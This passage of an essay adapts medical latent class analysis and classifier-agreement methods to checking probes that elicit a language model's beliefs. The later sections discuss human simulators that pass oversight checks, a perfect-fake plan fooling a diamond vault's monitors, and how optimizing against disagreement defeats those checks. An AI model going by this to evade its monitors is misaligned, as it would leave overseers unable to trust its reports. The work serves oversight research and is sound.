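| 3 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 1 | 15 | 9 |

Having enough numbers doesn't guarantee a solution. If two populations have the same prevalence, for example, the second only repeats the information in the first.

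### Recovering the accuracy of two tests

Suppose doctors give a blood test and a scan to 1,000 people in a general practice and 1,000 in a hospital clinic. The prevalence is 10% in the practice and 50% in the clinic. The blood test has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%, and the scan has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. The researcher knows none of this and sees only the following counts:

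| Blood test | Scan | General practice | Hospital clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 90 | 370 |
| Positive | Negative | 180 | 180 |
| Negative | Positive | 80 | 80 |
| Negative | Negative | 650 | 370 |

A test's false-positive rate is 1 minus its specificity. Let its *gain* be its sensitivity minus its false-positive rate. Then, in either population,

Share positive on a test = false-positive rate + prevalence × gain

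The tests also come out positive together more often than they would by chance, because both respond to the disease. If their errors are otherwise unrelated,

Excess = (share positive on both) − (share positive on blood test) × (share positive on scan) = prevalence × (1 − prevalence) × (blood test's gain) × (scan's gain)

Now let *p* be the prevalence in the practice and *q* the prevalence in the clinic. The researcher can find both, and the accuracy of each test, as follows:

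1. The blood test is positive for 27% of people in the practice and 55% in the clinic. The scan is positive for 17% and 45%. Both shares rise by 0.28, so each test's gain multiplied by (*q* − *p*) is 0.28.
2. The excess is 0.09 − 0.27 × 0.17 = 0.0441 in the practice and 0.37 − 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.1225 in the clinic.
3. Dividing each excess by 0.28² removes the gains. This leaves *p*(1 − *p*) = 0.5625(*q* − *p*)² and *q*(1 − *q*) = 1.5625(*q* − *p*)².
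4. Subtracting one equation from the other gives *q* = 0.5. Substituting this gives *p*² − *p* + 0.09 = 0, so *p* is 0.1 or 0.9.
5. If *p* = 0.1, each gain is 0.28/0.4 = 0.7. The blood test's false-positive rate is 0.27 − 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.2, so its specificity is 80% and its sensitivity 90%. The same sum for the scan gives 90% and 80%.

These are the true values, and the researcher found them without any diagnoses. But *p* = 0.9 fits the counts equally well, with 90% of the people in the general practice ill and a blood test that has a sensitivity of 20% and a specificity of 10%. Hui and Walter rule out such mirror-image solutions with prior knowledge, such as that the established test is better than chance. An unsupervised probe has the same ambiguity.

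Hui and Walter applied their method to two skin tests for tuberculosis, the established Mantoux test and the newer Tine test. They used results from 555 people in a school district in the southern United States and 1,322 at a sanatorium in Missouri. The estimated prevalence was 2.7% in the school district and 71.7% at the sanatorium. The Mantoux test missed an estimated 3.4% of cases and the Tine test 3.1%. These estimates were close to the 3.0% and 3.3% that the tests had missed among 362 patients whose tuberculosis was confirmed by bacterial culture. This comparison does not check the estimated false-positive rates.

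The method makes three assumptions, which *Evaluation of three 3ABC ELISAs for foot-and-mouth disease non-structural antibodies* lists in a study of cattle tests:

- The prevalence differs between the populations.
- Each test is equally accurate in every population.
- The tests are conditionally independent. Once we know whether someone is ill, the result of one test tells us nothing more about the result of the other.

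Hui and Walter thought conditional independence was reasonable for tests that work on unrelated principles, such as an X-ray and a blood test. But their example used two skin tests, and someone whose immune system reacts weakly might test negative on both.

### Tests that make the same mistakes

Suppose the blood test and the scan are as accurate as before but tend to fail on the same people. Among the ill, 6% now test negative on both instead of 2%, and among the healthy, 6% test positive on both instead of 2%. The number of people positive on both tests rises to 130 in the practice and 410 in the clinic. The same calculation then gives wrong answers:

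| | True | Estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence in the practice | 10% | 15% |
| Prevalence in the clinic | 50% | 50% |
| Blood test: sensitivity | 90% | 95% |
| Blood test: specificity | 80% | 85% |
| Scan: sensitivity | 80% | 85% |
| Scan: specificity | 90% | 95% |

The wrong estimates reproduce all eight counts exactly, so the researcher has no sign of a problem. Testing more people would only make the wrong values more precise.

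Pepe and Janes (2005), in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, found a much larger error in real data. They had the results of three hearing tests on 666 people and knew which people really had impaired hearing. They ran a latent class analysis that ignored this knowledge and assumed conditional independence, then compared its estimates with the truth:

| | Estimated | True |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 54% | 42% |
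| Test 1: sensitivity / specificity | 84% / 87% | 66% / 60% |
| Test 2: sensitivity / specificity | 76% / 87% | 63% / 64% |
| Test 3: sensitivity / specificity | 90% / 69% | 75% / 46% |

The analysis gave the 207 people who tested positive on all three tests a 99% probability of impairment, but only 63% of them were impaired. It gave the 162 people who tested negative on all three a probability of about 1%, but 23% of them were impaired.

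Pepe and Janes derived formulas that explain the bias. Under conditional independence, two tests can be correlated only because both detect the condition. The calculation therefore treats any correlation as evidence of accuracy, even if it comes from shared mistakes. With three tests, nobody can check the assumption, because the model has seven unknowns and the data provide only seven independent numbers. Pepe and Janes strongly cautioned against using the method in that case. The published version, *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007), is milder and recommends that researchers justify their assumptions about dependence, partly from biological knowledge of how the tests produce their results.

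With four or more tests, the data have spare degrees of freedom, so statisticians can add terms for shared errors to the model. Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, showed that adding the wrong terms can bias the estimates of sensitivity, specificity and prevalence, and that with few tests, comparing how well the models fit may not reveal which is right. *Latent Class Analysis*, a paper on diagnosing the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, reports that two common forms of dependence are typically very difficult to tell apart with ten tests or fewer, and few studies have more than ten.

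Researchers often look for shared errors by fitting a model that assumes independence and checking which pairs of tests it fits badly. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* (Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones, 2024) evaluated this method on simulated data from four tests, where tests 1 and 2 shared errors among the ill. The simulations covered 504 combinations of settings, with 1,000 datasets for each. Three standard checks flagged tests 1 and 2 in 10% to 12% of the datasets, and wrongly flagged tests 3 and 4 in 50% to 65%.

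In one of their settings, all four tests had a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, so any two with independent errors would agree on 82% of people. Shared errors raised the agreement between tests 1 and 2 to 87%. To match this, the fitted model overstated the sensitivities of tests 1 and 2 and understated the specificities of tests 3 and 4. It then predicted that tests 3 and 4 would agree on 79% of people instead of the actual 82%, so the checks flagged tests 3 and 4 even though their errors were independent.

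Larger samples made the estimates more misleading. The 95% intervals for the sensitivities of tests 1 and 2 contained the true values about 18% of the time across all settings, but only about 5% of the time with 5,000 people per dataset. The checks worked as intended mainly when tests 3 and 4 were much more accurate than tests 1 and 2.

It is better to know in advance which tests are likely to share errors. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* uses data from 320 patients with fever at a hospital in northeast Thailand, some of whom had melioidosis, a bacterial infection. The patients had a bacterial culture and four blood tests for antibodies. Antibodies from an earlier infection could cause false positives on several blood tests at once, so the original analysts compared models that allowed for different kinds of dependence among those tests.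 For probes, the nearest equivalent to this biological knowledge is knowing how each one was trained. Two probes on the same activations are likely to share errors, as two antibody tests are.

### Verifying a few cases

A small number of definitive diagnoses can expose shared errors. In the example with shared errors, 130 people in the general practice tested positive on both the blood test and the scan. The wrong estimates imply that 124 of them are ill, but only 76 are. If doctors gave 20 of the 130 a definitive test, they would find about 12 ill people instead of the 19 implied by the estimates.

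*On Estimating Diagnostic Accuracy From Studies With Multiple Raters* (2008), a follow-up by Albert and Dodd, combines data from patients whose condition doctors have verified with data from patients whose condition they haven't. It finds that this makes it easier to choose between models of dependence, and applies the approach to X-ray images for stomach cancer. According to the US National Institutes of Health's *Evaluating Diagnostics in the Absence of a Gold Standard*, verifying even a small percentage of cases makes the estimates insensitive to the assumed dependence.

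This approach suits questions whose labels are expensive but obtainable. A laboratory could run a probe on 2,000 designed proteins, measure a random 100 of them, and use all 2,000 to estimate the probe's accuracy. Researchers can't do this for questions such as the one about the factory in Tanzania, because they would have no cases of the same kind that they could verify.

### Verification bias and spectrum bias

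In ordinary medical practice, doctors don't choose at random which patients get the definitive test. Verification bias arises when researchers evaluate another test on only those patients.

For example, if a test has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and 100 of the 1,000 people who take it are ill, it is positive for 80 of the ill and 90 of the healthy. Doctors biopsy all 170 of these people, but only a tenth of the 830 who tested negative. That tenth includes 2 of the 20 ill people the test missed and 81 of the 810 healthy people who tested negative. Among those biopsied, the sensitivity appears to be 80/82, or 98%, and the specificity 81/171, or 47%.

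The remedy is to count each biopsied person who tested negative as ten people, which restores the original 20 and 810. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that this kind of correction assumes doctors chose whom to verify based only on the result of the test under study. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues found 48 methods for correcting verification bias. Some allow the choice to depend on other things, but researchers then have to assume how those things affected it.

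Checkable questions are like the verified patients, except that they are selected by whether people can settle them rather than by the probe's score. Reweighting can't correct for this, because it relies on verified cases to represent similar unverified ones. In the SmartVault, for example, researchers have no labelled perfect fake to give more weight to.

Doctors sometimes give a weaker reference test to patients who don't get the stronger one, which is called differential verification. The equivalent for elicitation is to label the hard questions with people's best guesses. The evaluation then includes every question, but it counts those guesses as correct on the questions where people are most often wrong.

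Spectrum bias comes from the mix of cases in a study. A test often looks better in a study that compares very ill patients with healthy volunteers than in a clinic full of doubtful cases. Suppose a test detects 95% of advanced cases but 50% of early ones. In a study where 90% of the patients with the disease have advanced cases, its sensitivity is 90.5%. In a clinic where 30% do, the same test has a sensitivity of 63.5%.

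Easy questions correspond to advanced cases of a disease. A probe that reads well-known facts accurately may do much worse on facts the model represents weakly. If researchers know how a test performs at each stage, they can calculate its sensitivity for a new mix of patients. They could similarly calculate a probe's accuracy on a new mix of questions from its accuracy at each level of difficulty, but only for levels where some questions have labels.

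Hui and Walter's method can also be undermined when the mix of cases differs between populations, because a test's accuracy may then differ too. Their estimates imply about 15 infected people in the school district and about 950 at the sanatorium, so the estimated rate of missed cases comes almost entirely from sanatorium patients and may not hold for infected people who feel well.

### Statements with a known prevalence

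Researchers who test probes have an advantage over doctors because they can set the prevalence of true statements without knowing any answers. If an uncheckable question has ten possible answers, exactly one of them right, and researchers turn each answer into a statement, 10% of the statements are true. A yes-or-no question gives a contrast pair, so 50% of the statements are true.

These are the same prevalences as in the general practice and the clinic. If a probe marks 27% of the ten-answer statements and 55% of the two-answer statements as true, the earlier equations give a gain of 0.28/0.4 = 0.7, a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%. The researchers need no labels, and since they use no second method, they don't have to assume anything about shared errors.

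They do have to assume that the probe has the same sensitivity and specificity on both kinds of statement. A method that picks one answer to each question at random and marks only that one as true violates this assumption. It marks 10% of the ten-answer statements and 50% of the two-answer ones as true, so the calculation gives a gain of 0.4/0.4 = 1, the value for a perfect method. But its picks are right only a tenth of the time on ten-answer questions and half the time on two-answer questions.

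A human simulator that always gave the same answer to each question would also appear perfect. Like the losses in contrast-consistent search, the calculation rewards consistency regardless of truth.

Another way to get two populations is to use a set of statements and their negations. If 30% of the statements are true, 70% of the negations are. But negation can change a probe's accuracy, as it did for Poulis and colleagues, so this approach also requires evidence that the probe is equally accurate on both sets. Researchers can look for that evidence using checkable statements, but they would then have to assume that the result also holds for uncheckable ones.

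### Construct validity

Latent class analysis divides cases into two groups, but it doesn't show what the members of each group have in common. *Bayesian latent class analysis produced diagnostic accuracy estimates that were more interpretable* analyses tests for tuberculosis outside the lungs. Some of these tests look for the bacterium, while another measures adenosine deaminase, an enzyme that can also be high in other diseases. If most of the tests in a study responded to inflammation, the hidden group might be patients with inflammation rather than patients with tuberculosis. Pepe and Janes make the related criticism that a test's accuracy is not well defined if doctors have no clinical definition of the disease.

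Some medical conditions are hard to define. *Toward an operative diagnosis in sepsis* argues that sepsis, a dangerous bodily response to infection, has no real gold standard. It compares the problem to measuring intelligence, fear or trust, which psychologists can observe only indirectly. Psychometrics is the study of such measurements.

In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed a way to validate tests of constructs. A construct is an attribute, such as anxiety, that people are assumed to have but that no single observation defines. Researchers use a theory of the construct to predict how it relates to other things, then check whether the test's scores follow those predictions. For example, scores on an anxiety test should rise before an examination and fall after successful treatment.

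Cronbach and Meehl list three possible explanations for a failed prediction: the test may not measure the construct, the theory may be wrong, or the experiment may have been a poor test of the prediction. Construct validity therefore depends on evidence from many studies, not on a single number.

The approach carries over to probes fairly well, because a model's beliefs also have no gold standard. If a probe reads a belief, its score should change when the model receives new evidence, stay the same when the question is reworded, and predict what the model does when its task depends on the answer. Slocum and colleagues tested planted facts in a similar way. Researchers can check these predictions even on questions whose answers nobody knows, because the predictions are about the model rather than the world.

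The weak point is the theory, because researchers still disagree about what a language model's beliefs should do, whereas psychologists can draw on long experience of how anxious people behave. A human simulator would also satisfy many of the theory's predictions. Its answer changes when the model receives evidence that people would find convincing, and stays the same when the question is reworded. To detect it, researchers would need to give the model evidence that people would overlook. They can do this only if they understand the evidence themselves, in which case they can already check the answer.

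### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a more specific procedure in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959). Researchers measure at least two traits by at least two methods and calculate the correlations between all the measurements. In this invented example, psychologists measure shyness and anxiety in schoolchildren, using a questionnaire and ratings by classmates:

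| | Shyness, questionnaire | Anxiety, questionnaire | Shyness, ratings | Anxiety, ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shyness, questionnaire | (0.85) | | | |
| Anxiety, questionnaire | 0.60 | (0.80) | | |
| Shyness, ratings | 0.45 | 0.20 | (0.80) | |
| Anxiety, ratings | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.55 | (0.75) |

The numbers in brackets are reliabilities, which measure how well repeated measurements agree. Two methods for measuring the same trait should also agree, which Campbell and Fiske call convergent validity. Here the correlations between methods are 0.45 for shyness and 0.30 for anxiety. This is encouraging because both are higher than the correlations between different traits measured by different methods (0.20 and 0.15).

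But measurements of different traits should also differ, even when the method is the same. This requirement is called discriminant validity, and the example fails it. Shyness and anxiety correlate at 0.60 on the questionnaire and 0.55 in the classmates' ratings, more than either trait correlates with itself across methods. A child's score therefore depends more on how the psychologists measured than on the trait they meant to measure. For example, some children may agree with every item on a questionnaire.

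For elicitation methods, the two traits could be whether the model believes a statement and whether it expects most people to believe it, and the methods could be a probe and direct questions. Researchers would train one probe for truth and another for popular belief, ask the model about both, and compare the results over a few hundred statements. If the two probes correlated at 0.9 with each other, but the truth probe correlated at only 0.5 with the model's direct answers about truth, the truth probe might well be measuring popular belief.

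Calculating the correlations requires no ground-truth labels, so researchers could fill in such a matrix for uncheckable questions. They would still need labelled statements, including some common misconceptions, to train the probes. They would also need to include enough questions on which the model thinks most people are wrong. On the others, the two traits coincide, so even a perfect probe for truth would correlate strongly with one for popular belief.

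A matrix can distinguish truth only from the alternatives that researchers include in it. They could add expert beliefs or political leaning as a third trait. Political leaning misled most of the methods that Canavan and colleagues tested. They couldn't add the beliefs of the best-informed possible observer in the same way, because nobody has labels for what that observer would believe about a perfect fake.

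## Agreement among independent elicitation methods

Suppose a probe, a model fine-tuned to be honest and a set of indirect questions all indicate that a model believes the factory in Tanzania is not making drones. Nobody can check any of these readings, but it would be a strange coincidence if three unrelated methods had made the same mistake. This reasoning needs three premises:

1. Each method does better than chance.
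2. The methods are conditionally independent, so their errors are unrelated once the truth is fixed.
3. The methods have no other common target, such as what a careful person would conclude.

Agreement among methods is strong evidence if their errors are independent. Suppose three methods are each right 80% of the time and "yes" and "no" are equally likely beforehand. When all three return "no", the probability that the answer is "no" is 0.8³/(0.8³ + 0.2³), or about 98%.

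The third premise is needed because people without labels can't tell whether methods track the truth or some other common target. Methods with another common target would make the same errors and so break the second premise, but people couldn't detect this from the answers alone. If three methods are independent given what a careful person would conclude, their answers will look just as they would if that conclusion were the truth.

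### From agreement rates to error rates

Two methods agree on a yes-or-no question when both are right or both are wrong. If their error rates are *e*₁ and *e*₂ and their errors are independent, then

Agreement = (1 − *e*₁)(1 − *e*₂) + *e*₁*e*₂

which rearranges to

2 × agreement − 1 = (1 − 2*e*₁)(1 − 2*e*₂)

Suppose three methods answer yes/no questions with 80% accuracy each and make independent errors. Any two of them are both right on 64% of questions and both wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68%. For two methods with agreement rate *a* and error rates *e*₁ and *e*₂, 2*a* − 1 = (1 − 2*e*₁)(1 − 2*e*₂). The left side is 0.36 for all three pairs, so 1 − 2*e* is either 0.6 for every method or −0.6 for every method, which means the error rate is 20% or 80%. Methods that were wrong 80% of the time would agree just as often, and only the assumption that the methods do better than chance rules them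 out.

The error rates of three methods can be estimated from how often they agree, even if the methods are not equally accurate. If two methods answer yes/no questions with independent errors, their agreement rate *a* satisfies 2*a* − 1 = (1 − 2*e*₁)(1 − 2*e*₂), where *e*₁ and *e*₂ are their error rates. If the first and second methods agree on 74% of questions, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%, then 2*a* − 1 is 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24 for the three pairs. This gives (1 − 2*e*₁)² = 0.48 × 0.32/0.24 = 0.64, so the first method's error rate is 10%, assuming each method does better than chance. The same steps give 20% for the second and 30% for the third. Two methods would not be enough, because they provide one equation with two unknowns.

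The calculation goes wrong if all three methods track what a careful person would conclude, and that conclusion is right 80% of the time:

| What the methods track | Pairwise agreement | Estimated error | True error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth, with independent errors on 20% of questions | 68% | 20% | 20% |
| The careful person's conclusion, read perfectly | 100% | 0% | 20% |
| The careful person's conclusion, with independent reading errors on 5% of questions | 90.5% | 5% | 23% |

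In the last two rows, the estimate is correct as a measure of how well the methods read the careful person's conclusion.

When honest methods are in the minority, they can even appear less accurate than the others. Suppose two of the three methods are human simulators and the third is a direct translator that is always right. The simulators agree with each other on every question and with the translator on 80% of them. The equations then give the simulators an error rate of 0% and the translator 20%, when the true rates are the reverse.

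### Estimating accuracy from agreement in machine learning

*Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Blum and Mitchell) derives the solution for three classifiers and tests it on NELL, a system that learns facts from web pages. NELL has several classifiers that decide whether a phrase belongs to a category such as "river" or "vegetable". They use different evidence, such as the adjectives or verbs that occur with the phrase, or its spelling (a name ending in "burgh" may be a city). The researchers had about 20,000 labelled phrases for each of 15 categories but did not use the labels in the calculation.

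Error rates estimated by assuming that three of the classifiers made independent errors were off by 2.8 percentage points on average. That is a large error for classifiers whose true error rates were below 10% in several categories, and some of the estimated rates were impossible or worse than chance. NELL's developers had put considerable effort into making the classifiers err independently, but according to the labels, pairs of classifiers were wrong together far more often than expected under independence. On average, the gap between the observed and expected rates was about eight times the expected rate.

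Without the independence assumption, infinitely many sets of error rates fit the observed agreement rates. Three classifiers have four observable agreement rates (one for each pair and one for all three) but seven unknown error rates (one for each classifier, and one for each pair and the trio being wrong together). Platanios and colleagues choose the solution in which the errors are as close to independent as the agreement rates allow. With all four NELL classifiers, this choice reduced the average error of the estimates to 0.5 points. On a harder task, guessing from brain scans which of two passages a person was reading, the estimates were off by 11 points with four classifiers and 4.4 with eight.

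A preference for independence is still an assumption. If three human simulators agree on everything, any shared error rate below 50% fits the data, and this method estimates it at 0%.

In two follow-ups, Platanios, Dubey and Mitchell (2016) use a Bayesian model, and Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017) add logical constraints, such as a rule that nothing belongs to two mutually exclusive categories. Both report estimates within a few percent of the true accuracy on real datasets.

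The simple formula also assumes that a method errs equally often on true and false statements. Suppose two conditionally independent methods each err on 30% of true statements and 10% of false ones, and the two kinds of statement are equally common. Both methods are then wrong together on 5% of statements, not the 4% given by multiplying their overall error rates. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) avoids this problem by using the covariances between classifiers' answers. As in latent class analysis, each covariance is a product of one number per classifier, so the equations can be solved for each classifier's number.

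*Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure* (Steinhardt and Liang, 2016) covers questions with more than two answers and methods that output probabilities. It requires an input that splits into three parts, or "views", that are independent given the right answer. The new data may otherwise differ greatly from the training data, so the method is attractive for questions unlike any that have labels. But unlabelled data can't show which recovered answer corresponds to which real one, as with the mirror-image solutions for medical tests. The method also needs many more examples when the views carry little information about the answer.

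Steinhardt and Liang also relax the independence assumption. People write the digit 4 in several ways, which makes errors on different views coincide. The views only need to be independent once the digit and the way of writing it are both fixed. A researcher could apply this to elicitation methods by dividing statements into four groups, according to whether they are true and whether a careful person would believe them. But the theorem requires methods that respond differently to all four groups, which methods that only answer yes or no can't do. The researcher would also have to work out which recovered group is which, without a labelled example of a falsehood that a careful person would believe.

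### Disagreement between copies

Other researchers estimate error from disagreement between near-copies of a model. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, trained pairs of image classifiers with the same design and data but different random starting weights or example order. The share of unlabelled images on which two copies disagreed was close to their error rate. This was surprising because two classifiers with the same error rate *e* can disagree on any share of the images from 0 to 2*e*.

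On yes-or-no questions, the disagreement rate between two copies equals their error rate only if each copy is also wrong on half of the questions that the other gets wrong. If two methods disagree on 10% of questions, this assumption gives an error rate of 10%, while assuming independent errors gives about 5%. *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (2021) illustrates this dependence on joint errors with two classifiers that are each right on two of four items and agree on two. The estimate is correct in that example only because they share exactly one error.

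Jiang and colleagues prove that disagreement equals error on average if the copies are well calibrated as a group, which means roughly that answers chosen by 70% of the copies are right 70% of the time. They also trained classifiers on one type of picture (photographs, art, cartoons or sketches) and tested them on the others. When the classifiers had been pretrained on a large image collection, disagreement approximately equaled error except in three cases: from photographs to cartoons, from photographs to sketches, and from sketches to photographs.

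Kirsch and Gal (2022) object in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* that the method is circular, because checking calibration on new data requires labels for those data. They also found that calibration gets worse as the copies disagree more, so the estimate is least reliable when people most need a warning.

### Errors that models share

Language models make the same mistakes much more often than chance would suggest. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% for random choices among the three wrong options. On another leaderboard with 349 models, the rate was 42%, against 13% for random choices. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more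 similar errors. More accurate models did too, even when their companies and architectures differed. Kim and colleagues note that *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

These percentages partly reflect wrong options that attract everybody. On yes-or-no questions, two wrong answers always match, so the key quantity is how often both methods are wrong. Even without a common misconception, differences in question difficulty can make methods err together more often than independent errors would predict, so that agreement makes the error rate look too low. Suppose three methods never err on half of the questions and independently err on 40% of the rest. Each has an error rate of 20%, but they agree pairwise on 76% of questions, and the agreement formula gives an error rate of 14%.

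Adding more models may not help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, while the best single model reached 90.5%. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. That is about the rate expected from 15 independent random guesses among four options, though the paper takes it as a sign that the group "knows" the answer.

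*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) also gives evidence in favour of agreement, reporting that consensus across models can beat process reward models, which judge a solution step by step. The whole panel agreed on a wrong answer in six of 198 science problems, two of which the paper sets aside. In each of the other four, the models shared a convention or rule of thumb. In one chemistry problem, for example, they all reported an enthalpy per mole by convention. Those four errors are a rate of about 2%, which is low enough to be useful, but more voting among the same models would not find them.

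A single model's agreement with itself is weaker evidence. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models gave to graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics, with 50 answers per question in each run. In 77% of cases on the science questions, the largest model gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, and in 48% of those cases that answer was wrong. It was more consistent than the smaller GPT-4.1 mini but no more accurate. In a small exploratory check, two of three Claude models, from a different company, also shared wrong answers with GPT more often than expected by chance.

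Different elicitation methods can make the same errors. Farquhar and colleagues compared the predictions of contrast-consistent search and PCA for several models and datasets. In every case, the two methods agreed more often than independent methods of the same accuracy would have. Both start from the same contrast pairs and normalized activations. Both also followed the opinion of a character named Alice when the prompt stated it, so a researcher who treated PCA as independent confirmation of contrast-consistent search would have become more confident in Alice's opinion.

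### Making methods more independent

One could choose methods with different access to the model, so that some failures affect one method and not another. A probe reads activations, a questioner sees only answers, and fine-tuning changes the model itself. For example, a probe may react to an irrelevant word in the prompt that doesn't affect the model's answers. But methods with different access can still fail for the same reason. If a model refuses a question without using its secret, a probe applied to the refusal and a judge who reads it may both miss the secret.

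Methods that read the same model also reproduce its mistakes. If the model has incorrectly learned that cakes bake at 450°F, three methods that perfectly elicit what it learned will all return 450°F.

Methods that use the same model may share its errors, which using different models would help avoid. But different models probably learned from much the same books and web pages, so the mistakes they share are likely to be common human mistakes. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) tries to predict which models will fail together from how similar the processes that generate their text appear to be. That could help people choose a more varied set of models.

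Different training data can help if each dataset rules out a different mistake. One probe might learn from arithmetic, another from misconceptions that scientists have corrected, and a third from forecasts that experts got wrong. The last two datasets would help rule out probes that predict ordinary opinion, but not probes that predict what the best-informed observer would believe. Methods that use no labels avoid this problem, but they can converge on any salient feature. In tests by Canavan and colleagues, ensembles of unsupervised probes only partly mitigated the problems.

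Researchers could also add a probe for popular belief and check that the other methods agree with one another more often than with this probe, as in the multitrait-multimethod matrix.

### Independence on checkable and uncheckable questions

Researchers can measure how often methods are wrong together only on questions with labels. Suppose three methods are all human simulators, and each misreads the careful person's conclusion on 10% of questions, independently of the others. The careful person is always right on the checkable questions and wrong on 30% of the uncheckable ones:

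| | Checkable questions | Uncheckable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise agreement | 82% | 82% |
| Error rate estimated from agreement | 10% | 10% |
| True error rate of each method | 10% | 34% |
| Two methods wrong together | 1% | 25% |
| Two methods wrong together if independent | 1% | 12% |

If the methods all track what a careful person would believe, they will pass every test of independence on the checkable questions, because nothing makes their errors coincide there. Their common target produces shared errors only on questions that the careful person gets wrong. The agreement rate doesn't change on those questions, so monitoring it won't reveal the shared errors.

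This example assumes the worst kind of method, but there is evidence that agreement becomes less trustworthy on harder questions even when they all have labels. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) looks at medical questions on which eight candidate answers all agree. On its hardest benchmark, MedXpertQA, the eight agreed on 29% of questions, and 79% of those unanimous answers were wrong. Eight independent answers that were each right half the time would all be right on only 0.4% of questions, so this much unanimity suggests that the answers were not independent.

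*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studies language models that judge other models' responses, and finds that more accurate judges don't necessarily make more independent errors. It discounts agreement among judges that tend to err together, and uses a small set of trusted examples to choose between this filtering and a plain majority vote. The same method would work for probes if the trusted examples resembled the questions of interest. If people can check all the examples but not the questions, a filter couldn't learn the relevant kind of shared errors from those examples.

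### What disagreement still shows

If two methods give opposite answers to a clear yes-or-no question, at least one of them is wrong. This doesn't assume the methods are independent, so it also holds on questions we can't check. It follows that two methods' average error rate is at least half their disagreement rate. The three methods that agree pairwise on 68% of questions must therefore have an average error rate of at least 16%. The true rate in that example was 20%.

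However, methods applied to two different models may disagree because the models hold different beliefs, in which case each method can be right about what its model believes. The disagreement still implies that one of the models is mistaken.

The disagreement rate puts a lower limit on the error rate but no upper limit, so methods that always agree could have any error rate. Disagreement also doesn't show which method is wrong, but the owner of the SmartVault may not need to know. She could choose to run only plans that every method indicates will keep the diamond in place, a rule that requires only one honest method. Suppose one of her three methods is a direct translator, two are human simulators, and each misreads its own target 5% of the time, independently. A plan that replaces the diamond with a perfect fake would pass all three checks about 4.5% of the time. If all three methods were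 simulators, it would pass about 86% of the time.

However, with these error rates, the rule would wrongly reject 14% of the plans that keep the diamond safe. With error rates of 20%, it would reject 49% of them, and the owner might start overruling it.

People can also challenge a suspicious agreement. *Unanimously Wrong* repeats the question with retrieved documents that argue against the unanimous answer. Across three benchmarks, the majority answer changed in 14% to 26.5% of the cases where it had been wrong and 3.3% to 5.5% of those where it had been right. An instruction to play devil's advocate changed none of the 746 unanimous answers it was tried on, so the content of the documents mattered. But most wrong answers did not change, and for a perfect fake nobody would have such documents to retrieve.

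Disagreement between methods also loses its value as a warning if a developer optimizes against it, either by training the methods until they agree or by searching for plans that satisfy all of them. Training could make the honest method copy the simulators, and the search would favour plans that every method wrongly approves. The developer could keep at least one method out of both processes and consult it only once, on the final plan. Looking for a new plan whenever this method rejected one would make it part of the search.
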